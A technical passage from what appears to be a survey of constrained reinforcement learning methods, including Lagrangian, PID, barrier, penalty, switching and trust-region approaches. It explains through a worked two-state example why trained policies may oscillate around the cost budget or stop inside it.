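Each iteration moves the policy's parameters a small step along the gradient of $J_r-\lambda J_c$ and then changes the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,[J_c(\pi_k)-d]\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. People often describe the multiplier as a penalty that grows when the policy violates the constraint, but this is only half of the rule. The update uses the residual with its sign, so slack lowers the multiplier, though never below zero.

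If the update counted only violations, the multiplier could never fall, so one that rose too high early in training would stay too high. In the two-state example, "always slow" is the best response to every multiplier above 1.5, so the policy would stay there with the whole budget unused. The floor at zero handles inactive constraints. With a budget of 1, even "always fast" stays under budget, so the multiplier falls to zero and the cost no longer affects training.

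As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it is a running total of past residuals. After $T$ iterations,

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}[J_c(\pi_k)-d]=\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

Therefore, if the multiplier stays bounded, the average cost approaches the budget, whatever the individual policies do. When the floor takes effect, the average cost can only be lower than this formula implies.

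### Best responses jump across the boundary

Suppose the program fully solves the decision problem for the current multiplier before changing it. In the two-state example, the optimal policy is "always fast" when the multiplier is below 1.5 and "always slow" when it is above. The multiplier starts at 0.05, and the step size is 0.3. "Always fast" exceeds the budget by 1/3, so the multiplier rises by 0.1 per iteration and reaches 1.55 after 15 iterations. The policy then changes to "always slow", which is under budget by 1/3, so the multiplier falls back to 1.45. The two policies alternate from then on.

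No policy in this sequence is on the constraint boundary. A smaller step size narrows the range of the multiplier, but the sequence still consists of the same two policies. Their occupancy measures do average out to the optimum, with weight 1/3 on "fast". The 15 infeasible policies at the start add a total of 5 units of excess cost, or 0.005 per iteration after 1,000 iterations.

### Gradient steps go round in loops

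Most programs take small policy steps instead of solving for the best response. To see the effect, let $x$ be the weight on "fast", and let both variables follow their gradients continuously at the same rate. The Lagrangian is $1+1.5x-\lambda(x-\tfrac13)$, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=1.5-\lambda,\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=x-\tfrac13.$$

Consider the squared distance from the optimum, $E=(x-\tfrac13)^2+(\lambda-1.5)^2$. Its rate of change is

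$$\frac{dE}{dt}=2(x-\tfrac13)(1.5-\lambda)+2(\lambda-1.5)(x-\tfrac13)=0.$$

The distance never changes, so the pair moves in a circle around $(\tfrac13,\,1.5)$. This holds while the multiplier stays positive and $x$ stays between 0 and 2/3, as they do on any circle with a radius of at most 1/3. The policy crosses the constraint boundary twice per loop, when the multiplier is highest and when it is lowest. The policy is farthest from the boundary when the multiplier passes through its correct value of 1.5. Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier when they trained a simulated four-legged robot.

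Over one loop, the multiplier returns to its starting value, so

$$\int_{\text{loop}}(x-\tfrac13)\,dt=\int_{\text{loop}}\frac{d\lambda}{dt}\,dt=0.$$

The time-averaged cost is therefore exactly $d$, and because reward is linear in $x$, the average reward is the optimal 1.5. The argument about cost uses only the multiplier's equation, so it applies to any closed loop in any problem, including neural network training. If the multiplier reaches zero, it can't decrease further, so some of the slack has no effect on it and the average cost falls below the budget.

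Taking steps in the action probability $p$ instead of $x$ distorts the circles but still gives closed loops. Finite steps can widen the loops. If both updates use the old values and the step size is 0.1, each iteration multiplies the distance from the optimum by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so a loop of about 63 iterations widens the circle by 37 per cent. If the multiplier's update uses the cost of the new policy, the loops stay roughly the same size.

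Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, who showed that a multiplier method behaves like an oscillator damped by the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Both are linear in the occupancy measure, so there is no curvature to damp the oscillation.

### How overshoot leaves a policy inside

Part of each loop lies in the feasible interior, and a large overshoot can make this part much longer. With non-negative costs, slack cannot exceed $d$, but a violation can be many times larger than $d$. The multiplier can therefore rise much faster than it falls.

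For example, suppose the two-state problem had a budget of only 1/15 and a multiplier step size of 0.1. The optimal multiplier would still be 1.5. If the network learned slowly and stayed at "always fast" while the multiplier rose from 1.5 to 3, the rise would take 25 iterations, because that policy exceeds the budget by 0.6. Suppose the network then changed to "always slow", which leaves a slack of 1/15. The multiplier would need 225 iterations to return to 1.5, and until then every gradient step would favour "slow". If training ended before then, the final policy would use none of the budget, although the method has no lasting tendency to stay inside the boundary.

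The policy may also recover slowly once the multiplier is low enough. With a single softmax parameter, the gradient at $p=0.01$ is about 17 times weaker than at $p=0.4$.

One safeguard is to cap the multiplier. If some policy has slack $\xi$, Ding and colleagues show that no optimal multiplier exceeds the difference between the best feasible reward and that policy's reward, divided by $\xi$. In the original two-state example, "always slow" gives a bound of $(1.5-1)\div\tfrac13=1.5$, which is exactly the optimal multiplier. If the best feasible reward is unknown, substituting the unconstrained maximum of 2 gives a cap of 3.

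### Adding friction with PID control

Control engineers call a rule that accumulates past errors integral control, and a thermostat that used only this rule would also overshoot. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which depends on the current residual, and a derivative term, which depends on the latest rise in cost. The three together form a PID controller. With $I_k$ for the accumulated residual, which also has a floor at zero, the multiplier becomes

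$$\lambda_k=\max\{0,\;K_I I_k+K_P[J_c(\pi_k)-d]+K_D\max(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_{k-1}))\}.$$

The proportional term damps the oscillation. In the continuous version of the two-state example, let $\lambda=I+K_P(x-\tfrac13)$, where $I$ accumulates the residual as before. The squared distance $(x-\tfrac13)^2+(I-1.5)^2$ now changes at the rate $-2K_P(x-\tfrac13)^2$, so it shrinks whenever the policy is off the boundary. With $K_P=1$, each loop reduces the swings to less than 3 per cent of their previous size. The policy still converges to the constrained optimum because the proportional term is zero on the boundary.

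The integral term is still necessary because a proportional term alone could hold the multiplier at 1.5 only if the cost stayed permanently above the budget. With $K_P=9$, for example, the cost would settle at 1/2 instead of 1/3. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls and raises the multiplier when the cost rises, even inside the feasible region, so it slows the approach to the budget and reduces overshoot.

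Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The ordinary multiplier method oscillated or overshot in most tasks. Raising its step size reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, but at high values the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations over a wide range of step sizes without this loss of reward.

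They also rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that learning would depend less on the scale of the rewards. Without rescaling, multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but raises the optimal multiplier in the example from 1.5 to 15, so reaching it in steps of 0.1 takes about 150 iterations instead of 15. On a simple navigation task, rescaling made the learning curves nearly identical across reward scales that differed by up to a factor of 100.

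Other tests are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier method, even after considerable tuning, and none of the multiplier methods converged on its robot-arm task. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a small experiment in which PID control removed the oscillation but ended with a reward far below the best. The experiment used the same step size for every method, so the controller may have been poorly tuned.

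### Average and last iterate

The older convergence theorems for primal-dual methods concern averages. Ding and colleagues studied natural policy gradient steps, which measure the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities. They proved that the average shortfall in reward and the average violation both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The policies can alternate forever between "always slow" and "always fast" and still satisfy this guarantee, because the slack of one offsets the violation of the other.

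The guarantee applies only if we draw a training policy at random for each use, and in the example about half of the draws would give "always fast". Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that practitioners instead use the final policy, which the guarantee does not cover. A last-iterate theorem does cover the final policy, and typically guarantees a reward within $\epsilon$ of the best and a violation of at most $\epsilon$.

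In the two-state example, slack is at most 2/3 of the shortfall in reward, so such a guarantee would also keep the final policy's residual between $-\tfrac23\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

#### The regularised method

One way to get a last-iterate guarantee is to add curvature to the Lagrangian. Ding and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which favours randomised policies, and a quadratic term in the multiplier, both with weight $\tau$. The quadratic term alone is enough to show the effect in the two-state example. It changes the multiplier's equation to

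$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=x-\tfrac13-\tau\lambda,$$

and the loops now spiral inwards. But the multiplier stops changing only when $x=\tfrac13+1.5\tau$, so the method converges to a slightly infeasible policy. With $\tau=0.02$, the cost settles at about 0.363. A smaller $\tau$ brings the end point closer to the boundary but also weakens the friction.

Because of this trade-off, the proven rate is slow. Ding and colleagues show that the final policy reaches error $\epsilon$ after about $1/\epsilon^6$ iterations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is a million iterations for an error of 0.1 and a trillion for 0.01. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with slack and that the program can evaluate policies exactly. To rule out a violation, one can train with a slightly smaller budget, which leaves the final policy on or just inside the true boundary.

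#### The optimistic method

Their other method uses the previous gradient at each iteration to predict where the policy and multiplier will go, then takes the actual step using the gradient at the predicted point. In a circular motion, this turns each step slightly inwards. With a step size of 0.1 in the two-state example, the distance from the optimum shrinks by about half a per cent per iteration, whereas ordinary simultaneous updates increase it by about as much. The method adds no terms to the problem, so the optimum doesn't shift and the end point is exactly $(\tfrac13,\,1.5)$.

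Ding and colleagues prove that the policy and the multiplier converge at a linear rate, meaning the bound on their distance from the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. They assume that all optimal policies visit the states with the same frequencies and that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The two-state example always starts in A, so the theorem does not cover it.

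The constant factor can also be extremely close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and four actions, the theorem allows a step size of at most about $6\times10^{-8}$, and the guaranteed progress per iteration is proportional to the square of the step size. A step size of 0.2 worked well in the paper's experiment, so the method may work much better than its guarantee suggests. The theorem does not allow a step size that large for any problem with two or more actions.

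### Results from 2024 to 2026

Later work has aimed for faster rates under weaker assumptions. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare the main results in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. They list a 2024 method by Müller and colleagues that has a rate of $1/\epsilon^{10}$ and handles several constraints, but only in tasks of fixed length. Another 2024 method, by Montenegro and colleagues, needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, but its rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. Lu, Lin and colleagues also say that the regularised method requires every state to be a possible starting state, while Ding and colleagues say that it does not.

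The augmented Lagrangian method of Lu and colleagues adds a quadratic penalty in the residual, which breaks the tie between policies at the optimal multiplier. In the two-state example, with penalty weight $\beta$ and multiplier $\lambda$, the best response exceeds the budget by $(1.5-\lambda)/\beta$. If $\beta=4.5$ and the multiplier starts at zero, the first policy is "always fast", which exceeds the budget by 1/3, and each later round halves the excess. The policies approach the boundary from outside without crossing it. Each round requires solving a difficult subproblem almost exactly, and the method needs about $1/\epsilon^6$ gradient evaluations in total.

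In the later paper, Lu and colleagues instead give the policy an entropy bonus at every step. Each multiplier then has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with the multiplier. With a bonus weight of 0.1 in the two-state example, raising the multiplier by 0.01 near the optimum lowers the probability of "fast" by about 0.02. With a bonus weight of 0.01, the same increase has ten times the effect, so a smaller bonus requires a more precise multiplier.

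Solving the policy problem accurately before every multiplier update takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient evaluations. Lu and colleagues prove that this accuracy is unnecessary, because the multiplier changes so little per iteration that a few policy steps are enough to track it. With $K$ policy steps per update and a good starting policy, the total number of gradient evaluations is about $1/\epsilon^{2+3/2^K}$, or $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ for a single step.

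| Method | Iterations or gradient evaluations for error $\epsilon$ | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised | $1/\epsilon^6$ | very small step sizes |
| Optimistic | $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ | unique optimal state frequencies, every state a possible start |
| Augmented Lagrangian | $1/\epsilon^6$ | every state a possible start |
| Entropy bonus, accurate policy solutions | $1/\epsilon^2$ | many policy steps per multiplier update |
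| Entropy bonus, one policy step | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | good starting policy |

These rates omit constants and, in most rows, logarithmic factors. After training, the entropy-based method uses the last multiplier to solve for a policy again, rather than returning the last policy. This extra solve adds a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

### What the theorems leave out for neural networks

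The rates in the table are for policies with a separate probability for every action in every state. Some extend to log-linear policies, which apply softmax to weighted sums of fixed features, but only if the features represent the action values very accurately. Lu and colleagues require the largest error over all states and actions to be of order $\epsilon^4$, so a final error of 0.1 requires features accurate to about 0.0001, ignoring constants. A neural network learns its features during training, and nobody can check this condition on every state of a large problem.

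The theorems for more general policies in Lu and colleagues' comparison assume that moving the parameters in any direction noticeably changes the action probabilities. Lu and colleagues point out that even log-linear policies violate this assumption. A network with redundant parameters also violates it, because some changes to its weights don't affect its output.

Estimation errors are a further obstacle, because the policy steps of Lu and colleagues converge only to within a margin that depends on the error in the estimated action values. With the step size of their single-step method and a discount factor of 0.99, the worst-case bound allows an error of 0.001 in these values to cause a loss of up to 60, when rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 100. Actual losses may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

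The evidence for neural policies is therefore experimental. Lu and colleagues combined the augmented Lagrangian with standard neural-network training on simulated robots, and the combination performed about as well as established methods. The faster entropy-based method has so far had only small tests with separate action probabilities for each state, and applying it to large control tasks remains future work.

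## Why barrier, penalty and switching methods can stop inside

In multiplier methods, the policy's cost moves above and below the budget during training, so whether the final policy has slack depends largely on when training ends. Other constrained methods replace the learned multiplier with a fixed barrier or penalty, a rule for switching between reward and cost, or a limit on each update. Some of these methods stop strictly inside the feasible region. This could happen because the reward has a local peak or a flat point there, or because of how the method handles the constraint.

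### When the reward gradient can vanish

Suppose a policy has a separate probability for every action in every state, and the process can start in any state. Every policy then visits every state, so the straight line from the boundary proof corresponds to a smooth path of policies from any feasible policy to an unconstrained maximiser. The reward changes at a constant rate along the line, so the reward gradient at the starting policy is zero only if that policy is also an unconstrained maximiser. If no unconstrained maximiser is feasible, the gradient is therefore non-zero at every feasible policy.

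Milosevic and colleagues also assume that every policy visits every state, which they note is a standard assumption for proving global convergence. Without it, a policy can get stuck in the interior. For example, suppose the process starts in state A and the budget is 1/6. A offers "slow" and a new action, "commute", which has zero reward and zero cost and leads to B. B offers "rest" and "work", both of which lead back to A. "Work" has a reward of 8 and a cost of 1.

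A policy that always goes slow, and would rest if it ever reached B, earns 1 and uses none of the budget. Commuting slightly more often lowers the reward, because the policy would only rest in B. Working more often in B changes nothing, because the policy never gets there. The policy is therefore stuck at 1, although the best feasible policy earns 11/6. If the process sometimes started in B, the policy would not be stuck, because working more often there would raise the reward immediately.

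When the reward gradient cannot vanish, the method must be the reason a policy stops inside the boundary. In the original two-state example, a method that aims for a cost of 0.3 to leave a safety margin gives up 0.05 of reward. A method that overestimates every cost by 10 per cent stops at a true cost of about 0.303 and gives up about 0.045. Step sizes that shrink too fast can also keep a policy inside. If they are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, they add up to 0.2. The reward gradient in $p$ is never above 1.5, so a policy that starts at "always slow" can never get past $p=0.3$, although the budget allows 0.4.

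With a restricted policy class, however, the reward itself can have local peaks inside the feasible region. In the earlier two-step task, where a policy goes right with the same probability $q$ at each step, the reward is $(1-q)^2+2q^2$ and the budget allows any $q$ up to 1/2. The reward falls until $q=1/3$ and then rises, so gradient ascent that starts below 1/3 ends at $q=0$ with a reward of 1. If it starts above 1/3, it ends on the constraint boundary with a reward of only 3/4.

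Here the interior stop is better, but a small change in the rewards reverses the order. If going left twice earned 1/2 instead of 1, the policy on the boundary would earn 5/8 and the one at $q=0$ only 1/2. Slack in a trained neural network can therefore arise either because the interior policy is better or because training stopped at a worse one, and the final cost alone does not show which.

### Log barriers

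A log barrier adds the logarithm of the slack, multiplied by a weight $\mu$, to the objective. The logarithm falls without limit as the slack approaches zero, so no policy on the boundary can maximise the new objective. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) adds this term to PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the action probabilities. The paper writes the weight as $1/t$, so a larger $t$ means a weaker barrier.

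With $x$ for the weight on "fast", the objective in the two-state example becomes

$$1+1.5x+\mu\log(\tfrac13-x).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $1.5=\mu/(\tfrac13-x)$, so the slack is $\mu/1.5$ and the lost reward is $\mu$. With $\mu=0.1$, the policy has a cost of about 0.267 and a reward of 1.4, and goes fast with probability 4/13. Dividing $\mu$ by the slack gives the effective multiplier on cost, and at the solution this multiplier equals 1.5, the reward gained per unit of extra budget.

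| Barrier weight $\mu$ | Expected cost | Expected reward | Largest stable step size in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.267 | 1.4 | 0.089 |
| 0.01 | 0.327 | 1.49 | 0.0089 |
| 0.001 | 0.3327 | 1.499 | 0.00089 |

#### The general bound

The same reasoning bounds the loss for $K$ constraints. Let $s_1,\dots,s_K$ be the slacks at the barrier optimum $x_\mu$, and set $\lambda_i=\mu/s_i$. The Lagrangian with these multipliers has the same gradient at $x_\mu$ as the barrier objective. It is linear in the occupancy measure, so $x_\mu$ maximises it over all policies. Its maximum is $R(x_\mu)+\sum_i\lambda_i s_i=R(x_\mu)+K\mu$. The maximum of the Lagrangian is never below the best feasible reward, so the loss is at most $K\mu$, or $K/t$ in the notation of Liu and colleagues.

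The actual loss may be smaller. With the "careful" action available and $\mu=0.1$, the barrier optimum is "always careful", which loses only 0.08. Constraints that are inactive at the true optimum can add to the loss, because their barriers also push the policy inwards. In the earlier version of the two-state example that also limits the weight on "rest" to 1/10, the loss with $\mu=0.1$ is about 0.141 when both constraints have barriers and 0.1 when only the limit on "rest" has one.

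Liu and colleagues state their bound for a parameterised policy, but their proof treats a point with zero gradient as a global maximiser of the Lagrangian. Such a point is a global maximiser in the linear program, but not in general for neural networks. In the two-step task where going left twice earns 1/2, $q=0$ is a local maximum of the barrier objective for every $\mu$. A policy that ends there earns 1/8 less than the best policy in its class, however small $\mu$ is.

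#### Shrinking the weight

A smaller $\mu$ reduces the lost reward but makes the objective harder to optimise. At the barrier optimum of the two-state example, the curvature is $2.25/\mu$, so gradient ascent in $x$ is stable only with steps below about $0.89\mu$. *CSPO* also notes that a larger $t$ makes the gradients near the boundary steeper. Liu and colleagues found in experiments that a larger $t$ can increase both reward and cost but slows convergence, and they suggest using binary search to find a compromise.

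*CLARA* (2021), a later paper on allocating resources in communication networks, notes that IPO keeps $t$ fixed during training and proposes adapting it. If the barrier weight shrinks gradually to zero, the barrier solutions trace a curve called the central path, which runs through the interior and ends at a constrained optimum. In the two-state example, this curve consists of the policies with slack $\mu/1.5$. Following the curve to its end removes the bias that comes from stopping partway with a fixed weight.

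#### Barriers for safety during training

Sometimes the barrier is there to keep policies in the interior. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) presents an algorithm meant to keep every policy feasible during learning, which may be necessary for a system that learns in the real world. The algorithm follows an estimated gradient of the barrier objective and adjusts the step size so that the next policy stays feasible. It does not need a simulator that can restart the process from an arbitrary state.

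They prove that, with high probability, all policies during training are feasible and the last one is nearly optimal. This takes about $1/\varepsilon^6$ samples to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ plus a term that depends on how well the policy class can represent good policies. The comparison method in their paper needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples but guarantees only that violations average out to zero. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, keeping every policy feasible therefore takes about 100 times as many samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

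Noisy estimates of the slack bias the policy further inward. The barrier gradient divides by the slack, and the average of $1/s$ over noisy estimates is higher than $1/s$ at the average estimate. If the estimates are equally likely to be half or one and a half times the true slack, the average inward push is a third stronger. With $\mu=0.1$, the policy in the two-state example would then settle at a cost of about 0.244 instead of 0.267.

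### Exact penalties

A barrier influences the policy everywhere in the interior. An alternative is a penalty that is zero for every feasible policy and grows in proportion to the violation:

$$R(x)-\kappa\max\{0,\;C(x)-d\}.$$

In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) use a penalty of this kind in their method P3O and prove that a finite weight $\kappa$ is enough to recover the constrained solution. In the two-state example, the penalised objective has slope 1.5 up to the budget and slope $1.5-\kappa$ beyond it, so any $\kappa$ above 1.5 makes the constrained optimum the only maximiser. If $\kappa$ is below 1.5, the maximiser is "always fast".

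*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives a short proof for convex problems in general. Let $\lambda^*$ be an optimal multiplier and suppose $\kappa>\lambda^*$. The penalty subtracts more from an infeasible policy's reward than the Lagrangian with $\lambda^*$ does. No policy's Lagrangian exceeds the best feasible reward, so an infeasible policy's penalised reward is strictly below the best feasible reward. Feasible policies incur no penalty, so the best of them still maximise the penalised reward.

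The penalty avoids the tie that affects the ordinary Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, because unused budget earns nothing.

Even when the penalty is exact, gradient steps may not settle at the maximiser. The objective has a kink at the budget, so its gradient jumps there instead of shrinking to zero. Suppose $\kappa=16.5$ and the step size in $x$ is 0.01. Each step inside the budget raises the weight on "fast" by 0.015, but each step outside lowers it by 0.15. The policy therefore spends ten of every eleven iterations inside and leaves about a fifth of the budget unused on average. With $\kappa=2$, it spends three quarters of the iterations outside.

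In this example, the share of iterations outside the budget is $1.5/\kappa$. A large weight, chosen to be safely above an unknown multiplier, therefore tends to keep the policy inside the budget, though smaller steps reduce the effect. This may help explain why P3O's final policies stayed well below the cost limit and earned less reward in Milosevic and colleagues' tests of C-TRPO.

### Switching between reward and cost

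At each iteration, *CRPO* (2020) estimates the policy's cost. If the estimate is at most $d+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a tolerance, the algorithm takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise it takes a step to reduce cost. Either step can use any standard policy optimisation method. CRPO uses no penalty or multiplier, so there is no multiplier learning rate to tune.

With accurate estimates, this rule does not keep the policy inside. In the two-state example, every reward step also raises the cost, so reward steps continue until the cost exceeds $d+\eta$. A cost step then lowers it, and the next reward step raises it again. With a tolerance of 0.02 and a step size of 0.01, the cost rises by 0.015 or falls by 0.01 per iteration and stays close to 0.353, slightly above the budget of 1/3.

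CRPO takes a step to increase reward whenever the policy satisfies the constraint. If the reward and cost gradients point in similar directions, this uses up the slack. A policy can stop inside the constraint boundary under this rule only where the reward step no longer changes it. Fan and colleagues object that a policy with plenty of slack satisfies the same inequality as one on the boundary, but CRPO still applies the reward step to the policy with slack.

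The interior policies that Fan and colleagues observed with CRPO on their navigation task therefore need another explanation. The cost estimates may have been too high, or the cost steps may have been much longer than the reward steps, which would produce the same asymmetry as a large penalty. The network may also have reached a local peak, or training may have ended too early. Their comparison does not show which of these happened.

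### Limiting each update

Another group of methods restricts how far the policy can move in one update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, which chooses the best policy within a small neighbourhood of the current one, called a trust region. Ideally, the search would consider only feasible policies in that neighbourhood, but checking this would require evaluating the cost of every candidate. CPO uses predictions from the current policy's data instead:

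$$\text{maximise } A_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta,\quad J_c(\pi_k)+A_c(\pi)\le d.$$

Here $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the predicted changes in reward and cost, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the action probabilities change.

The cost condition matters only when the trust region extends past the budget. Suppose each update can change the weight on "fast" by at most 0.05. Starting from "always slow", the weight reaches 0.30 after six updates, none of which the cost condition affects. The cost condition stops the seventh update at exactly 1/3, and the policy stays there. With exact predictions, CPO therefore has no interior bias in this example.

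Milosevic and colleagues say that in practice CPO tends to oscillate around the boundary and overshoot it, because its cost estimates are noisy and the constraint takes effect late. In Liu and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, CPO learned faster than IPO but stopped improving once it satisfied the constraint, while IPO went on to reach a higher reward at a lower cost. CPO's exact update does not explain this result, which shows that a method with a built-in bias can still end with a better policy than one without.

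#### A barrier inside the trust region

C-TRPO, the method that Milosevic and colleagues presented in *Embedding Safety into RL*, uses a barrier to decide how far each update may go. The objective is still the predicted reward. Let $s$ be the current slack and $s'$ the predicted slack of the new policy. With a logarithmic barrier, the trust region consists of the policies that satisfy

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)+\beta\left[\frac{s'}{s}-\log\frac{s'}{s}-1\right]\le\delta.$$

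The term in brackets is zero if the slack stays the same, and it grows without limit as $s'$ approaches zero. A trust region of finite size therefore contains only policies with positive predicted slack. If the first policy is feasible and the predictions are exact, all later policies are feasible.

Each update can use only a fixed share of the remaining slack, because the term depends on the ratio $s'/s$. With $\beta=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this share is at most about 38 per cent, so ten updates of this size would leave less than 1 per cent of the original slack. The policy gets as close to the boundary as we like without crossing it.

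The bracketed term also has zero slope at the current policy, so a short enough step in any direction is allowed, including one that raises cost. The updates can therefore stop inside the boundary only where the reward gradient is zero, and no such point exists under the conditions of the landscape argument. By contrast, a barrier in the objective still pushes the policy inwards even when the policy is not changing.

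Milosevic and colleagues prove this for an idealised version that updates the policy continuously with exact gradients. They assume that the parameters can produce every policy and that small parameter changes can move the policy in every direction. Under these assumptions, the policy stays in the feasible region and its reward converges to the constrained optimum. If several policies are optimal, it converges to the one closest to the starting policy, as measured by a divergence that includes the barrier.

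Their proof translates the flow into occupancy space, where the reward is linear and the feasible set is convex. The translated flow follows a central path whose barrier measures distance from the starting policy. One can check this in the two-state example. Leave out the part of the divergence that concerns action probabilities, and set $\beta=1$. The flow slows down near the boundary according to $ds/dt=-1.5s^2$, which gives

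$$\frac1s=\frac1{s_0}+1.5t,$$

where $s_0$ is the initial slack. The same policy maximises the reward minus $1/t$ times the barrier divergence from the starting policy. From $p=1/4$, the reward is about 1.438 at time 10, 1.491 at time 100 and 1.499 at time 1,000. There is no bias in the limit, but after any finite time some budget remains unused.

#### What changes in the practical version

The practical algorithm estimates costs from samples, so a policy can still leave the feasible region. C-TRPO then ignores reward and reduces cost until the policy is well inside again, which in the experiments meant an estimated cost of 80 per cent of the limit. In the two-state example, this would take the policy back to a cost of 0.267 and a reward of 1.4, where a log barrier with $\mu=0.1$ also stops. If training ended soon after such a recovery, the recovery alone would leave the final policy with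 slack.

Milosevic and colleagues ran both CPO and C-TRPO with and without this recovery rule. The rule reduced violations for both and slightly lowered C-TRPO's reward. Even without the rule, C-TRPO accumulated less excess cost during training than CPO did with it, which suggests that the barrier itself helps.

In the experiments, $s\log s$ also replaced the logarithm because it performed better. With this choice, the practical version of the barrier term equals the current slack when $s'=0$, so it stays finite at the boundary. An update can therefore reach the boundary once the slack is small enough, but it can't go to a predicted violation. The parameter $\beta$ controls how cautious the updates are, and as it approaches zero, the update becomes the CPO update. In the experiments, the reward began to fall when $\beta$ rose above about 1, partly because estimates of the barrier term were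 noisy.

### The case for approaching the boundary late

C-TRPO's updates are expensive for large networks and undefined outside the feasible region. C3PO, the method in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, approximates them with a penalty that also works for infeasible policies. With $s$ for the current slack, each update maximises

$$A_r(\pi)-\kappa\max\{0,\;A_c(\pi)-\min(s,\,ws)\},$$

while PPO's usual mechanism limits the change in the action probabilities. The rate $w$ lies between 0 and 1. A feasible policy can increase its predicted cost by a fraction $w$ of its remaining slack without penalty. As the policy gets closer to the boundary, the point at which the penalty begins moves outwards too, but never past the budget.

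Setting $w=1$ gives P3O, where the penalty begins at the budget. The experiments used $w=0.05$, which corresponds to a barrier trust region with a radius of about 0.0013. If every update used its full allowance, 1 per cent of the initial slack would remain after about 90 updates. When the policy is infeasible, $\min(s,ws)$ equals $s$ and the update is the same as in P3O.

Milosevic and colleagues argue that this slow approach can lead to better final policies. In the linear program, they note, many methods reach the constrained optimum regardless of their route. But with a neural network, the constraint boundary is usually curved and nonconvex in the space of policies. A policy that reaches it early may get stuck at a local optimum that satisfies the constraint but earns little reward, or it may oscillate and end up infeasible. On this view, staying feasible during training need not reduce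 the final reward and may increase it.

Such traps exist in the two-step task, where keeping a policy away from the boundary early on can lead it to a poor local optimum or help it avoid one. With the original rewards, a policy that starts at $q=0.4$ and follows the reward gradient ends on the boundary with a reward of 3/4, although $q=0$ earns 1. Adding a log barrier with $\mu=0.2$ to the objective would push the policy to $q=0$ from any feasible start, and it would stay there as $\mu$ shrank. But if going left twice earned only 1/2, the same procedure would still end at $q=0$, earning 1/2 instead of the 5/8 available on the boundary.

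C3PO would not escape the trap in this task. At $q=0.4$, the reward gradient points towards higher cost, so the policy would still move to $q=1/2$, only more slowly. Limiting the rise in cost can change the outcome only if the policy can meanwhile improve in some other way, for example by finding actions that earn more at the same cost. A network with many parameters can often do this, which makes the argument plausible for large problems, but no theorem guarantees that slowing the rise in cost leads to the better optimum.

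The experimental support is also indirect. A schematic drawing illustrates the argument about local optima, and the paper shows learning curves from individual tasks, some of which it describes as hand-picked. C3PO averaged higher rewards than earlier penalty methods over eight simulated tasks, though its final costs ranged from far below the limit to about twice the limit. These averages are consistent with the argument, but they do not show that reaching the boundary early caused the other methods' lower rewards.

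P3O is the closest comparison, because the two methods have the same update when $w=1$. But Milosevic and colleagues ran P3O with the parameters recommended in its paper, so the two methods could differ in more than $w$. A direct test would vary only $w$ and record when each run first came close to the budget and its final reward.

When $w$ is small, errors in the cost estimates can also keep a policy inside, even without a local optimum. In the two-state example, a policy with a slack of 0.02 could raise its predicted cost by only 0.001 per update when $w=0.05$. If the estimation error is larger than that, the penalty often applies to updates that are in fact within the allowance. With the large penalty weight of 30 used in the experiments, such errors could stop the policy before it reaches the boundary.

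## Updates that steer toward the boundary from both sides

Switching rules, barriers and trust regions move a policy closer to the budget only because using more of the budget raises the reward. Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), which Fan and colleagues proposed in August 2026, adds a term that moves the policy's cost towards the budget whether or not the reward rises. The term raises the cost when the policy is under budget and lowers it when the policy is over budget.

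### The two parts of the update

Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the expected reward and cost with respect to the policy's parameters, and let $\delta=J_c(\pi)-d$ be the residual. BSPG removes the part of the reward gradient that lies along the cost gradient:

$$g_r^{\perp}=g_r-\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c.$$

Here $\langle g_r,g_c\rangle$ is the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and $\|g_c\|$ is the length of the cost gradient. The remainder $g_r^{\perp}$, which Fan and colleagues call the tangential component, is perpendicular to the cost gradient, so a small step along it barely changes the cost.

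The normal component depends on the residual:

$$g_b=-\frac{\delta}{\|g_c\|+\varepsilon}\,g_c,$$

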